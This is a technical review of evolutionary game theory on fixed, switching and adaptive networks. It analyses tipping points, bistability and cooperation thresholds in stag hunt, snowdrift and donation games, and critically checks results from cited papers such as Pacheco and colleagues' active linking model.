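With death-birth updating, the stag hunt remains bistable for any number of neighbours k, but full cooperation becomes much easier to reach. With birth-death updating and three neighbours, the tipping point rises to 100 per cent cooperators, so bistability disappears. In the snowdrift game with three neighbours, every mixed starting population ends in full cooperation under death-birth updating and in full defection under birth-death updating.

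A fixed network can also make a prisoner's dilemma bistable, as long as it is not a donation game. Take R = 4, S = 0, T = 4.5 and P = 1, so that R − T is −0.5 and S − P is −1. Defection dominates in a well-mixed population. Under death-birth updating with four neighbours, H is 1.05. Adding it makes both differences positive, so cooperation dominates. With five neighbours H is 0.75, which makes only R − T positive, and the game becomes a stag hunt with a tipping point at 50 per cent cooperators. With six neighbours the tipping point rises to 82 per cent, and with seven or more defection dominates again, so this game is bistable only with five or six neighbours.

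### Strong selection

Segovia-Martin's players always copy the highest earner, so selection is as strong as possible. The game has S = P, and any positive H turns it into a snowdrift game with a stable mixture, or into a harmony game if T is close to 1. With eight neighbours, the weak-selection equation gives a cooperator share of (9 − T)/[54(T − 1)] in the stable mixture. The table compares this with the simulated shares after 100 steps.

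| T | Weak selection, equation | Strong selection, random graph | Strong selection, lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 100% | 92% | 94% |
| 1.20 | 72% | 50% | 90% |
| 1.50 | 28% | 7% | 90% |
| 1.65 | 21% | 0.3% | 21% |
| 1.80 | 17% | 0.4% | 0.005% |

Weak selection gives a smooth decline that depends only on k. Under strong selection the decline is abrupt, and two graphs with the same k can give very different results because the exact shapes of small groups matter. The agreement at T = 1.65 is a coincidence. The update rules also differ, so selection strength may not explain the whole difference. According to Santos and colleagues, networks on which some players have many more ties than others significantly increase the survival of cooperation when selection is strong.

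### Fixed ties, changing payoffs

In some recent models the ties stay fixed but the payoffs respond to what the players do, much as grazing changes a pasture. In Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, the payoffs depend on the current share of cooperators. At full cooperation they are the usual ones, and at full defection the two strategies have exchanged payoffs. For a well-mixed population this multiplies the usual payoff difference by 2x − 1:

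f − g = (2x − 1)[(S − P)(1 − x) + (R − T)x].

A harmony game thus becomes bistable with a tipping point at one half, and a prisoner's dilemma acquires a stable mixture at one half.

Chen and colleagues then simulated the model on a lattice of 10,000 players with four neighbours each and very strong selection (β = 100). With R = 3, S = 1, T = 2 and P = 0, every population that started with more than 10 per cent cooperators ended in full cooperation, whereas a well-mixed population would need to start with more than 50 per cent. When T was above 3, cooperation settled at about 18 per cent with P = 0 and about 35 per cent with P = 2. They conclude that populations on the lattice do not end in full defection.

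That conclusion goes somewhat too far. The players only imitate, so full defection is still absorbing. At T = 3.5 and P = 0, starts above about 15 per cent cooperators settled near 20 per cent, while lower starts gave about 4 per cent. These figures are averages over 20 runs, so the 4 per cent could also come from four runs at 20 per cent and sixteen at full defection. Telling these cases apart would require the results of individual runs. The lattice also does not always help cooperators. With these payoffs, a well-mixed population that starts with more than half cooperators settles at 67 per cent cooperators, compared with about 20 per cent on the lattice.

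Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026), in *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*, give every tie its own state. Cooperation is the better choice on a depleted tie, and defection is better on a rich one. Ties between cooperators tend to become rich and ties between defectors tend to become depleted, so each strategy creates conditions that favour the other. In well-mixed populations, they often found that full cooperation and full defection were both stable, although one might expect this feedback to produce a mixture.

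Full cooperation and full defection can both be stable when ties change state much faster than players change strategy. Let u, v and z be the fractions of time that a tie is depleted when it joins two cooperators, one player of each kind, and two defectors. With the payoffs that Betz and colleagues used, the averages over both tie states are R = 3 + 2u, S = v, T = 4 − v and P = 2 − 2z. Full cooperation is stable if 2u + v is greater than 1, and full defection is stable if v + 2z is less than 2. Both conditions hold together over a wide range of values. In their main example, u is 0.27, v is 0.56 and z is 0.70, so 2u + v is 1.10 and v + 2z is 1.96. The average game is then a stag hunt with a tipping point at 31 per cent cooperators.

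Their simulations agree with this estimate, even though strategies still changed in 30 per cent of the steps. With 1,000 players, all connected to one another, and β = 5, populations that started with up to 20 per cent cooperators approached full defection, and those that started with at least 40 per cent approached full cooperation. Runs that started at 30 per cent varied widely. The researchers repeated the test on sparse networks of 10,000 players and found no bistability. When each player had ten random neighbours, cooperation increased from every starting level, including 1 per cent. With four neighbours, the population moved towards an intermediate level of cooperation. The bistability may have been easy to remove because a rare cooperator among defectors earned only about 0.04 less than the defectors.

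Betz and colleagues also found a case where a population reaches a pure state by chance. When only 5 per cent of steps updated ties, their equations for a well-mixed population predicted endless swings between nearly full cooperation and nearly full defection. In simulations with 1,000 players, one strategy died out within a single swing. On networks with four neighbours, the swings faded and the population settled at about 57 per cent cooperators.

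Sparse networks can also have the opposite effect, making both full cooperation and full defection stable. Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of feedback-evolving games in structured populations*, combined birth-death updating with a shared environment that cooperators improve and defectors degrade. If S − P is 2 and T − R is 0.5 when the environment is in good condition, then according to their conditions two outcomes are stable with three or four neighbours, full cooperation in a good environment and full defection in a ruined one. Which one the population reaches depends on the starting environment as well as the starting share of cooperators. With six neighbours, the cooperative outcome becomes a mixture with 95 per cent cooperators, and in a well-mixed population it has 80 per cent.

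### Networks that change on their own schedule

A network can also change for reasons unrelated to the game, such as the seasons or shift work. Such changes can hurt cooperators by breaking up their clusters, but Su, McAvoy and Plotkin (2023) show in *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* that they can also help. In their model, players play donation games with death-birth updating and weak selection. After each update, the network may switch to another from a fixed set, with a probability that depends only on the current network.

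They derived an exact condition for a single cooperator to be more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators. The condition uses trios made up of a player who is about to copy someone, a cooperator in one neighbouring position and a rival in another. Selection favours cooperation if the cooperator's expected payoff, averaged over all such trios, is higher than the rival's. The average weights each network by the share of time it is in use. It also weights the copying player's position by the chance that a strategy there would take over without selection, calculated on the next network. The expected payoffs depend on how long ago the strategies in two positions had a common origin, because positions with a recent common origin are more likely to hold the same strategy.

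In the main example, two communities are joined by a single tie. One is a star, in which a central player is connected to all the others and they are connected only to that player, while in the other community everyone is connected to everyone. The two communities swap structures from time to time. If the network never changes, selection favours cooperation only in populations of fewer than 17 players, and then only at a high benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c). If the network changes about once in the time it takes each player to update once, selection favours cooperation in large populations when b/c is above roughly 7. With several communities of each type and 1,200 players, the b/c threshold falls from 188 on a fixed network to 3.5 on a changing one.

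Cooperators spread quickly in a star and decline more slowly in a dense community. On a fixed network, they take over the star but then stop spreading, because almost everyone in the dense community keeps defecting. This can last a long time, until a defector reaches the centre of the star and defection spreads from there. If the two communities swap structures soon enough, cooperators gain in each community in turn. The advantage of switching disappears if each network lasts for more than about 2.4N updates per player.

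Switching does not help on every network. Su and colleagues also split the ties of a single network without communities into two sets and alternated between them. The threshold was roughly twice as high when almost all the ties were in one set as when they were split evenly. With an even split, alternating between periods of fast and slow switching typically lowered the threshold by 20 per cent.

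Thresholds of this kind only compare takeovers that start from a single player, so they cannot reveal a tipping point.

*Complex Network Modelling with Power-law Activating Patterns and Its Evolutionary Dynamics* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) models a network with permanent ties, in which each player alternates between active and inactive periods. The lengths of these periods follow a power law, so most are short and a few are very long. Only active players play and copy. Zeng and colleagues prove that without mutation every two-strategy game ends in full cooperation or full defection. The same happens in any finite population of imitators, so the result is not evidence that either state is stable. They also simulated a donation game with b/c = 12 and eight neighbours, in which active players revised their strategies once per unit of time on average. Runs reached full cooperation or full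 defection by about time 1,000.

They also give a threshold for cooperation in the donation game. If a is the share of time that a player is active, it is

b/c > (N − 2) / {N[1 − (1 − a)^k]/k − 2}.

When everyone is always active, this becomes (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), which is close to k in a large population. With 1,000 players and four neighbours, it is 4.02. If players are active 62 per cent of the time, as in the main simulations, it rises only to 4.12. The difference is smaller with eight neighbours, so inactivity hardly matters unless players are idle most of the time or have very few neighbours.

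The simulations broadly matched the formula for four and eight neighbours. With twelve and sixteen, cooperation often did better than the formula predicts, and Zeng and colleagues describe the condition as sufficient but not necessary in those cases. But the results for 1,000 players are too noisy to confirm or rule this out. Each estimate comes from 2,000 runs that start with a single mutant, and without selection only about two of those runs would end with the mutant's strategy taking over.

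## Ties that change much faster than strategies

On an adaptive network, a player's behaviour affects which ties form and how long they last. This is easiest to analyse when ties settle into a balance before anyone changes strategy. Pacheco and colleagues solved this case with a model they call active linking, in which fast-changing ties can turn the donation game into a stag hunt. A population that would always have ended in full defection then becomes bistable.

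### How ties form and break

Cooperators seek new ties with propensity αC and defectors with propensity αD. Two players without a tie form one at a rate equal to the product of their propensities. Ties between two cooperators break at rate δ(CC), ties between a cooperator and a defector at rate δ(CD), and ties between two defectors at rate δ(DD). Cooperators benefit as long as their ties with defectors break sooner than their ties with each other, so players don't need to recognise a defector in advance.

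Let X be the number of ties between cooperators and M the number of pairs of cooperators. M − X of these pairs have no tie yet, so

dX/dt = αC²(M − X) − δ(CC)X.

At balance, the share of cooperator pairs that have a tie is

L(CC) = αC² / [αC² + δ(CC)].

The same reasoning gives L(CD) = αCαD / [αCαD + δ(CD)] and L(DD) = αD² / [αD² + δ(DD)]. None of these shares depends on the initial network or on the number of cooperators. Doubling every formation and breaking rate makes ties change twice as fast but leaves the shares unchanged.

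In the main example, both propensities are 0.4, so every missing tie forms at rate 0.16. The breaking rates are 0.1 for two cooperators, 0.8 for a cooperator and a defector, and 0.32 for two defectors. When tie formation and breaking balance, ties join 62 per cent of cooperator pairs, 17 per cent of mixed pairs and 33 per cent of defector pairs. In a population of 50 cooperators and 50 defectors, a cooperator has about 38 ties, of which 78 per cent are with other cooperators. A defector has about 25 ties, of which 34 per cent are with cooperators.

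Bara, Turrini and Andrighetto (2023), in *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks*, derive the same balance from a more general set of equations. They point to experiments in which cooperators rarely dropped one another, while everyone regularly dropped defectors. At such rates, L(CC) is close to 1 and L(DD) is close to 0. Cooperators form a dense core with mostly isolated defectors around it, whatever the initial network.

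### The same players in a different game

If ties reach their balance before strategies change, a player's expected payoff is the sum, over everyone else, of the payoff from the game times the chance of having a tie. Per member of a large population, this gives

f = L(CC)Rx + L(CD)S(1 − x) for cooperators and

g = L(CD)Tx + L(DD)P(1 − x) for defectors.

Fast ties multiply each of R, S, T and P by the share of ties of the matching type. The new payoffs are those of a well-mixed population playing a different game, so the four cases of the replicator equation apply to them.

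In the donation game P is 0, so ties between defectors have no effect on payoffs. What matters is how much rarer mixed ties are than ties between cooperators. Pacheco and colleagues measure this by

r = [L(CC) − L(CD)] / L(CC).

This is the assortment of the network. It is 0 if the two kinds of tie are equally common and 1 if cooperators and defectors never have ties with each other. Dividing all the new payoffs by L(CC), which affects only the pace, leaves R′ = b − c, S′ = −(1 − r)c, T′ = (1 − r)b and P′ = 0. The two incentives to cooperate are then

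R′ − T′ = rb − c and S′ − P′ = −(1 − r)c.

The first is positive when r exceeds c/b. The second is negative for every r below 1. The donation game therefore becomes a stag hunt when r exceeds c/b, and it can never become a snowdrift or harmony game while any mixed ties remain. The advantage of cooperating is

f − g = r(b − c)x − (1 − r)c,

which is zero at the tipping point

x = (1 − r)c / [r(b − c)].

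The tipping point exists because cooperators benefit from assortment only if there are other cooperators to link with. A lone cooperator can link only with defectors and loses c on each tie. As cooperators become more common, they gain more from one another, while defectors' gains are limited because they have few ties to cooperators.

Pacheco and colleagues note that r > c/b has the same form as Hamilton's rule, the condition in biology for helping relatives, where r is how closely two individuals are related. With active linking, however, this condition only makes full cooperation stable. It would make cooperation dominant if everyone had the same number of partners and r were the extra chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates, because f − g would then be rb − c at every share of cooperators.

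Ties that change quickly can support cooperation in much denser networks than fixed ties. On the regular graphs of the previous section, weak selection with death-birth updating favours cooperation in the donation game only if b/c exceeds the number of neighbours. In the example here, b/c is 2 and players have dozens of ties.

### What happens as assortment grows

The table shows the effect of r when b = 1 and c = 0.5. The last two columns come from the fixation formula for 100 players with β = 0.1, payoffs summed over ties, and L(CC) kept at 62 per cent.

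| r | R′ − T′ | S′ − P′ | Tipping point | Chance of full cooperation from 50 cooperators | Chance from 1 cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 67% | 0.6% | Below 1 in 10¹⁹ |
| 0.73 | 0.23 | −0.14 | 37% | 96% | 1 in 180 million |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | −0.05 | 11% | Over 99.99% | 1 in 100 |

When r = c/b, which is 0.5 here, the tipping point is at 100 per cent cooperators. When r is slightly higher, full cooperation is stable, but a small group of defectors can overturn it. The tipping point falls quickly as r increases. It reaches 50 per cent when r = 2c/(b + c), which is two thirds here, and above that value of r most starting points lead to full cooperation.

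As r approaches 1, the tipping point approaches zero, but in a very large population full defection stays stable for every r below 1. In a finite population, a few cooperators can cross a very low tipping point by chance. At r = 0.99, where the tipping point is 1 per cent, a single cooperator among 99 defectors takes over about one time in ten, and ten cooperators succeed almost nine times in ten. Simulations at this value could easily make cooperation look dominant, although it becomes so only at r = 1. There, a lone cooperator has no ties and loses nothing, and any larger group of cooperators earns more than the defectors.

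Getting close to r = 1 requires mixed ties to be very short-lived. Suppose everyone has the same propensity α to form ties, and ties between cooperators last p times as long as mixed ties. Let θ be α² divided by δ(CC). Then

r = (p − 1) / (p + θ),

and the tipping point becomes (1 + θ)c / [(p − 1)(b − c)]. In the main example p is 8 and θ is 1.6. A large θ makes cooperation harder, because players replace broken ties so quickly that nearly everyone has ties with everyone, as in a well-mixed population.

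Pacheco and colleagues also consider ties whose lifetime is proportional to the average payoff of the two players. A mixed tie then lasts half as long as a tie between cooperators, so p = 2, and full cooperation is stable only if b/c exceeds 2 + θ. With b/c = 2, this rule never makes full cooperation stable. With b/c = 5 and θ = 1.6 it does, but the tipping point is at 65 per cent cooperators.

### Checking the published example

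For the rates in the main example, r is 0.729 and the formula gives a tipping point of 37 per cent. The caption of the paper's simulation figure gives about 35 per cent. Population size doesn't explain the difference, because excluding ties to oneself in a population of 100 raises the tipping point to between 38 and 39 cooperators.

The discrepancy hardly affects the results, since all the simulated populations started with 50 cooperators. It would matter more for starts near the tipping point. The fixation formula gives a 59 per cent chance of full cooperation from 40 cooperators, 10 per cent from 30, and 0.3 per cent from 20. Without active linking, each defector on the complete network earns 50.5 more than each cooperator, and even 50 cooperators have a negligible chance of reaching full cooperation.

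Both pure states are very durable in this example. If mutation were rare and equally likely in both directions, the population would spend nearly all its time in full cooperation in the long run. But if it started in full defection, about 180 million mutant cooperators would have to appear, on average, before one took over.

### The snowdrift game loses its mixture

In the snowdrift game with a shared cost, R = b − c/2, S = b − c, T = b and P = 0. After the same rescaling, the two incentives to cooperate are

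R′ − T′ = rb − c/2 and S′ − P′ = (1 − r)(b − c).

The second is positive for every r below 1, so full defection is always unstable. The first is positive when r exceeds c/(2b), which makes the game a harmony game. This threshold is half the one for the donation game with the same b and c.

As r increases, the mixture shifts gradually towards full cooperation. With b = 1 and c = 0.8, it contains 33 per cent cooperators when r = 0, 44 per cent when r = 0.2 and 58 per cent when r = 0.3. At r = 0.4 it merges with full cooperation, which becomes stable. With the tie rates of the main example, r is well above this threshold, and every population that starts with both strategies ends in full cooperation.

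Pacheco and colleagues describe one cooperator as enough to take over the population in this game, which is true in a very large population without chance events. Among 100 players at β = 0.1, a lone cooperator's strategy dies out about 70 per cent of the time, because defection can still spread by chance while cooperators are few. With ten cooperators at the start, cooperation takes over 98 per cent of the time.

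The paper also describes defectors as certain to take over in the snowdrift game on the complete network. But selection is strong when payoffs are summed over 99 partners, and the population would stay near one third cooperators for trillions of generations before they did.

When ties change much faster than strategies, both the donation game and the snowdrift game nearly always reach full cooperation from a start of 50 cooperators. Only the donation game has a tipping point, a difference that would show up if runs started with ten cooperators instead. About one in 100,000 runs of the donation game would then reach full cooperation, compared with 98 in 100 runs of the snowdrift game.

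### When ties are not so fast

The rescaled payoffs are exact only when ties change infinitely fast. *Coevolutionary games* (2009), a review of models in which strategies and other features of a population evolve together, describes a gradual shift to the fixed-network results as ties change more slowly.

Pacheco and colleagues simulated populations at different tie speeds, starting every run with all players tied to one another. At each step, the whole population revised its strategies with probability Ta/(Ts + Ta); otherwise, the program updated ties. Tie speed is the ratio Ts/Ta. When it was very low or very high, the fraction of runs that ended in full cooperation matched the analytical prediction for that extreme. The crossover between the two predictions depended on selection strength.

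The paper's text places this crossover at a Ts/Ta between 0.01 and 0.1, but the figure caption gives that range for Ta/Ts, which would mean a tie speed of 10 to 100.

The version in the text cannot be right for the donation game at β = 0.1. It implies that the fast-tie prediction, full cooperation in 96 per cent of runs, already holds at a tie speed of 0.1. At that speed, ten of every eleven steps are revisions, so 83 per cent of runs would go through two revisions before any tie changed. On the initial network, one revision by the whole population reduces cooperators from 50 to about 25 per cent, and a second reduces them to about 7 per cent, far below the tipping point.

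The caption's range is more plausible. If it is correct, the fast-tie result holds at about 100 or more tie updates per strategy revision, and the fixed-network result holds below about 10. These numbers don't carry over directly to other models, because the paper doesn't specify how many ties change in one update. Santos and colleagues' simulations, in which players rewire ties one at a time, have their own critical tie speed.

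### Totals, averages and copying neighbours

In an ordinary well-mixed population, adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing, because only the differences between payoffs matter. With active linking it can change the type of game, because players collect the extra amount once for every tie. Suppose maintaining a tie in the main example lowers each player's payoff by 1, so that R = −0.5, S = −1.5, T = 0 and P = −1. Having many ties is now a burden, and cooperators have the most ties when cooperation is common. The rescaled game is a snowdrift game with a stable mixture at 21 per cent cooperators. If each tie instead adds 1 to each player's payoff, the game stays a stag hunt and the tipping point falls from 37 to 30 per cent.

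When P is not zero, ties between defectors also matter. In the stag hunt from the first section (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 2), the same tie rates lower the tipping point from 67 to 25 per cent.

In *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma*, Yoshino and Masuda (2010) found that cooperation still evolves under active linking when each player's payoff is divided by their number of neighbours. This suggests that cooperators do not succeed only because they have more ties over which to add up payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma on static networks, cooperation does not evolve when payoffs are divided in this way.

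Averaging payoffs over a player's ties, rather than summing them, can change which end states are stable. Near full cooperation, almost all of everyone's partners cooperate, so a defector averages about b per tie and a cooperator about b − c. If ties change fast and players can copy anyone in the population, full cooperation is therefore unstable however high r is. With the main example's tie rates, b = 1 and c = 0.3, averaged payoffs give a tipping point at 14 per cent cooperators and a stable mixture at 77 per cent. Summed payoffs would give a tipping point at 16 per cent and stable full cooperation. At c = 0.5, averaging makes defection dominant.

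In *Selection pressure transforms the nature of social dilemmas in adaptive networks*, Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues write that changing ties affect the spread of strategies by altering both the payoffs and who imitates whom. The change in who imitates whom has no effect in the basic model, where players compare themselves with anyone in the population.

Suppose instead that a randomly chosen player considers copying a random neighbour. In the main example, with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, a cooperator has about 38 neighbours and a defector about 25. When a cooperator and a defector are linked, the defector is therefore more likely to pick the cooperator than the reverse. Even if β is 0, so that payoffs have no influence, switches to cooperation are 1.56 times as frequent as switches to defection.

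When cooperators are rare, they have fewer ties than defectors, so the bias favours defectors. The network alone makes both pure states stable, with a tipping point at about 27 per cent cooperators. As selection gets stronger, payoffs have more influence and the tipping point rises, to about 33 per cent at β = 0.1 and towards 38 or 39 per cent at high β. Copying neighbours can also keep full cooperation stable when payoffs are averages. With c = 0.5, this holds for β below about 2.6.

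### Players who stop cooperating with defectors

Cooperators in the basic model keep helping a defector until the tie breaks. In *Repeated games and direct reciprocity under active linking*, Pacheco, Traulsen and colleagues (2008) replaced them with reciprocators, who, as in the repeated game in the first section, cooperate with each new partner until that partner defects. Pacheco and colleagues assumed that a tie lasts much longer than a round, and that the time between strategy changes is much longer still.

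Let τ(RR) be the average number of rounds for which a tie between two reciprocators lasts, τ(RD) the same for a reciprocator and a defector, and α² the chance per round that a missing tie forms. Active linking is then equivalent to that repeated game, with two reciprocators cooperating for

s = τ(RR) × [1 + α²τ(RD)] / [1 + α²τ(RR)]

rounds. Full reciprocity is stable if s exceeds b/(b − c), and the tipping point is at c / [(b − c)(s − 1)].

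Longer ties with defectors help reciprocators by making s larger, whereas cooperators in the basic model do better if such ties break quickly. A reciprocator loses to a defector only in the first round of a tie. If the tie breaks, the two may link again, and the defector can then exploit the reciprocator in a new first round.

For example, if ties between reciprocators last 100 rounds, ties between a reciprocator and a defector last 10, and α² is 0.01, then s is 55, and with b = 2c the tipping point is at 1.9 per cent reciprocators. If the ties with defectors last 50 rounds instead, s is 75 and the tipping point falls to 1.4 per cent. Forming ties too eagerly raises the tipping point. With the original tie lifetimes and α² = 1, s is about 11 and the tipping point is at 10 per cent.

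### Players who differ in how they drop ties

In the models described so far, every cooperator drops defectors at the same rate. Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2010) review versions of active linking in which players react to bad partners in different ways, in *Coevolution of Cooperation, Response to Adverse Social Ties and Network Structure*. They report that cooperation increases with the number of possible reactions, and that this holds for all two-player social dilemmas.

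The rescaling works for any number of types, so a small example can show how variety among cooperators might help. In a donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5, quick cooperators break ties with defectors at rate 0.8 and slow ones at rate 0.2. The other rates match the main example. If all cooperators are slow, r is 0.28, below c/b, so every mixed population ends in full defection.

In a population that starts with 40 per cent quick cooperators, 40 per cent slow cooperators and 20 per cent defectors, the defectors initially earn more than either kind of cooperator. But slow cooperators lose the most to defectors and decline fastest, which increases the population's assortment and leaves defectors with fewer partners to exploit. In the replicator equation, defectors rise to about 25 per cent and then die out.

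The population is still bistable. If quick cooperators are rare enough at the start, defectors take over before quick cooperators become common. The outcome now depends on both how many cooperators there are and how many of them are quick, so no single share of cooperators is the tipping point.

In *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* (2008), Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues examine similar differences in a model where dissatisfied players move a tie to a new partner. Each player's willingness to move ties is a number between 0 and 1. The simulations had 1,000 players with 30 ties on average, at a maximum tie speed of 2.5 and β = 0.005. Making defectors less willing to move ties increased the fraction of runs that ended in full cooperation, and making cooperators less willing reduced it. Even when only defectors moved their ties, cooperation did better than on a fixed network.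 Van Segbroeck and colleagues attribute this to the defectors' search for partners, which gives some players many more ties than others.

They then let players copy a neighbour's willingness along with the neighbour's strategy, with a maximum tie speed of 5. When the temptation payoff T was below 1.8, cooperators usually won and willingness hardly changed, because players soon had only partners they wanted to keep. Between 1.8 and 2.1, where the usual outcome shifted from full cooperation to full defection, selection strongly favoured cooperators who reacted quickly. Selection favoured quick defectors at every value of T, though less strongly as T increased.

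Fan, Leung and Turrini, in *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks*, removed both imitation and fixed tie rates. Their 100 players were computer programs that learned from their own payoffs when to cooperate, when to accept a tie and when to break one. The game was a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = −1, T = 5 and P = 0, and the nominal tie speed was 1. During the first 500 training episodes, the players learned to defect. They then learned to drop defectors and keep cooperators, and later to answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. After about 10,000 episodes, everyone was cooperating. With random partners, the players learned to defect and kept defecting.

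Imitators with fixed tie rates would probably have stayed in full defection after such a start. The learners could leave it because they kept trying both actions and could treat cooperators and defectors differently. Widespread defection was therefore temporary for them, whereas it is a stable end state in the donation game with active linking.

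## Switching partners about as fast as strategies change

When ties settle before anyone changes strategy, one set of rescaled payoffs describes the whole network. This no longer works if ties and strategies change at similar speeds, because a player's partners then depend on everything that has happened so far. Researchers mostly study this case with simulations, and small differences in the rules for moving a tie can change which end states exist.

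### A contest over every tie

Santos and colleagues start with 1,000 players, half of them cooperators, and give each player 30 random partners. The payoffs are R = 1, S = −1, T = 2 and P = 0, which is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Players add up their payoffs over all their ties, and β is 0.005.

In a strategy step, a random player may copy a random neighbour under the Fermi rule. In a tie step, the program picks a random tie and checks whether the two players it connects want to keep it. Players are satisfied with a partner who cooperates and dissatisfied with one who defects, whatever their own strategy.

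Two cooperators therefore keep their tie. When a cooperator is tied to a defector, the cooperator wants to leave and the defector wants the cooperator to stay. The Fermi function gives the player with the higher payoff a better chance of getting their way. If the cooperator wins, they move the tie to a random neighbour of the defector. Two defectors both want to leave, and the winner, chosen in the same way, moves the tie to one of the other's neighbours.

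At the start, a typical cooperator has 15 cooperating and 15 defecting partners and earns 0, while a typical defector earns 30. At β = 0.005, the cooperator has a 46 per cent chance of winning a contest against the defector, so defectors have only a slight advantage.

Van Segbroeck and colleagues use the same rule for finding new partners and describe it as a realistic limit on what players know and whom they can reach. The rule also favours players who already have many ties, because they have more neighbours through whom others can find them. It keeps the network connected, because if Ann leaves Bob for Bob's neighbour Carla, she can still reach Bob through Carla. Players also cannot lose their last tie, so nobody ends up alone.

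### The critical tie speed

Santos and colleagues ran 100 simulations at each value of W, the ratio of tie updates to strategy updates. Cooperators disappeared when W was low and took over when it exceeded a critical value near 4.

This critical value rises with the number of ties per player. One reason is that each tie step examines only one tie, and a network with 30 ties per player has 15,000 ties. At W = 4, a generation has 1,000 strategy steps and 4,000 tie steps, so each tie is examined about once every four generations. With twice as many ties, each would be examined half as often. Defectors also gain more when players have more ties, because players add up their payoffs from all their ties. In a randomly mixed network, defectors lead cooperators by c per tie, which is 30 points with 30 ties and 60 with 60.

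According to *Coevolutionary games*, players differ most in their number of ties at the critical tie speed. The rules suggest that this is because the inequality has the most time to build up there. Ties move only while there are defectors, and well-connected players tend to gain more ties. Near the critical speed, neither strategy has a clear advantage, so the competition lasts longest. At higher speeds, cooperators win sooner, and the network then stops changing.

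At lower speeds defectors win, and their ties keep moving because no defector is ever satisfied. Everyone then earns zero, so each contest has equal odds, and players with many ties have no payoff advantage to help them keep those ties. Van Segbroeck and colleagues report that the network settles into a steady pattern with some inequality in the number of ties, which is smaller the more defectors there are.

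### A tipping point or a switch

The published curve shows how many runs starting from 50 per cent cooperators reached full cooperation, so its sharp rise near W = 4 has two possible explanations. Defection may be dominant below this speed and cooperation above it. Alternatively, full cooperation and full defection may both be stable over a wide range of speeds, while the share of cooperators needed to reach full cooperation falls as ties change faster, dropping below 50 per cent at W = 4.

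A rough calculation for a single cooperator among defectors favours the first explanation. The cooperator earns −30 and each of its neighbours earns 2, so on a fixed network it is slightly more likely to switch to defection than to pass on its own strategy. However, cooperators never lose ties under these rules, because defectors want to keep them as partners and a cooperator who leaves a defector moves the tie to a new partner. Some of the defectors who leave one another also link to the cooperator. If it has an average number of ties, it gains about W new ones per generation.

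A lone cooperator with more neighbours has more chances to be copied. Once it has 37 ties and everyone else has about 30, it is more likely to pass on its strategy than to lose it. Reaching 37 ties takes between one and two generations at W = 4, which is about as long as a lone cooperator lasts. At W = 1 it takes about six, which is usually too long.

The reverse happens to a single defector among cooperators. At first it earns 60 while its neighbours earn 28, but it loses about 0.9W ties per generation as they leave. Once it is down to 26 ties, it is more likely to switch to cooperation than to pass on defection. At W = 4 that takes about one generation.

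Full cooperation therefore seems to become stable at roughly the same speed of partner switching at which full defection becomes unstable. If so, the curve shows a switch from one dominant strategy to the other, perhaps with a narrow bistable range between them. The calculation ignores differences among the neighbours, so it cannot replace simulations. Running the model at W = 6 with 5 per cent cooperators at the start would be a good test. If most of those runs also ended in full cooperation, that would rule out a tipping point anywhere near 50 per cent.

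The result depends on weak selection. The cooperator loses a point for each extra tie to a defector, and at higher β that loss has more effect on who copies whom. At β = 0.01 the cooperator needs 51 ties instead of 37. Above about β = 0.012 no number of ties is enough, so full defection stays stable against a lone cooperator however fast ties change. If runs that start with half cooperators still reach full cooperation at such a β, and full cooperation is stable, the population is bistable.

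Santos and colleagues also found that lower values of β make it easier for cooperators to wipe out defectors. They explain that weaker selection improves the chances of players with low payoffs, and cooperators start with the lower payoffs.

### Why another model has an optimum

In a similar model, Fu, Wu and Wang (2009) found instead that cooperation did best when ties changed at an intermediate speed, and that faster changes could reduce it. Lee, Malik and Mucha describe the rules in detail and explore the model further in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive networks* (2018).

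Each step picks a tie between a cooperator and a defector. With probability w, the two players compare payoffs and one copies the other. Otherwise the cooperator drops the defector, without a contest, and links to a random player from the whole population. When w is low, ties change more often than strategies are updated, with nine tie changes per strategy update at w = 0.1 and one at w = 0.5.

| | Santos and colleagues | Fu, Wu and Wang |
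|---|---|---|
| Who can leave a defector | Anyone who wins the contest | Cooperators only, with no contest |
| New partner | A neighbour of the old partner | Anyone in the population |
| Ties between two defectors | Keep moving | Never move |
| Can the network split? | No | Yes |
| Outcome with very fast ties | Full cooperation | Close to the starting mix |

The payoffs are R = 1, S = 0, T = 1 + u and P = u, where u is between 0 and 1. This is a donation game with b = 1 and c = u in which both players also receive u for every tie. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 players with 10 ties on average and a selection strength of 30, so the player with the higher payoff almost always won a comparison. Half the players cooperated at the start.

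When u was 0.2, the final share of cooperators rose at first as w increased from zero, then fell to nothing near w = 0.4. When u was 0.8, the share only fell, reaching zero around w = 0.1. When u was 0.01, cooperators came to dominate as strategy updates became more frequent. The best speed for switching partners therefore depends on the game, and switching more slowly is better when defecting brings almost no advantage.

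This is because cooperators need time to start earning more than defectors, and defectors need a chance to copy them. At the start, an average cooperator earns 5 and an average defector earns 5 + 10u, which is 7 when u is 0.2. If ties then change but strategies don't, the cooperators catch up after about 600 tie changes. Once there are no ties left between cooperators and defectors, cooperators earn 15 on average and defectors earn 1. But by then no defector has a cooperating neighbour to copy, so the cooperators' success has no further effect.

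The network begins with about 2,500 ties between cooperators and defectors. Removing them takes about 5,000 moves, because roughly half of all moves land on another defector. At w = 0.01, only about 50 strategy updates happen in that time, too few to change the composition of the population much. At w = 0.1, there are about 550, many of them after cooperators have taken the lead. If w is too high, defectors win most of the early comparisons, leaving few cooperators to benefit from better partners.

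Cooperators take longer to catch up when u is larger. At u = 0.8, they need about 2,100 tie changes instead of 600. This explains why cooperators disappear at a much lower w when the payoff from defecting is high.

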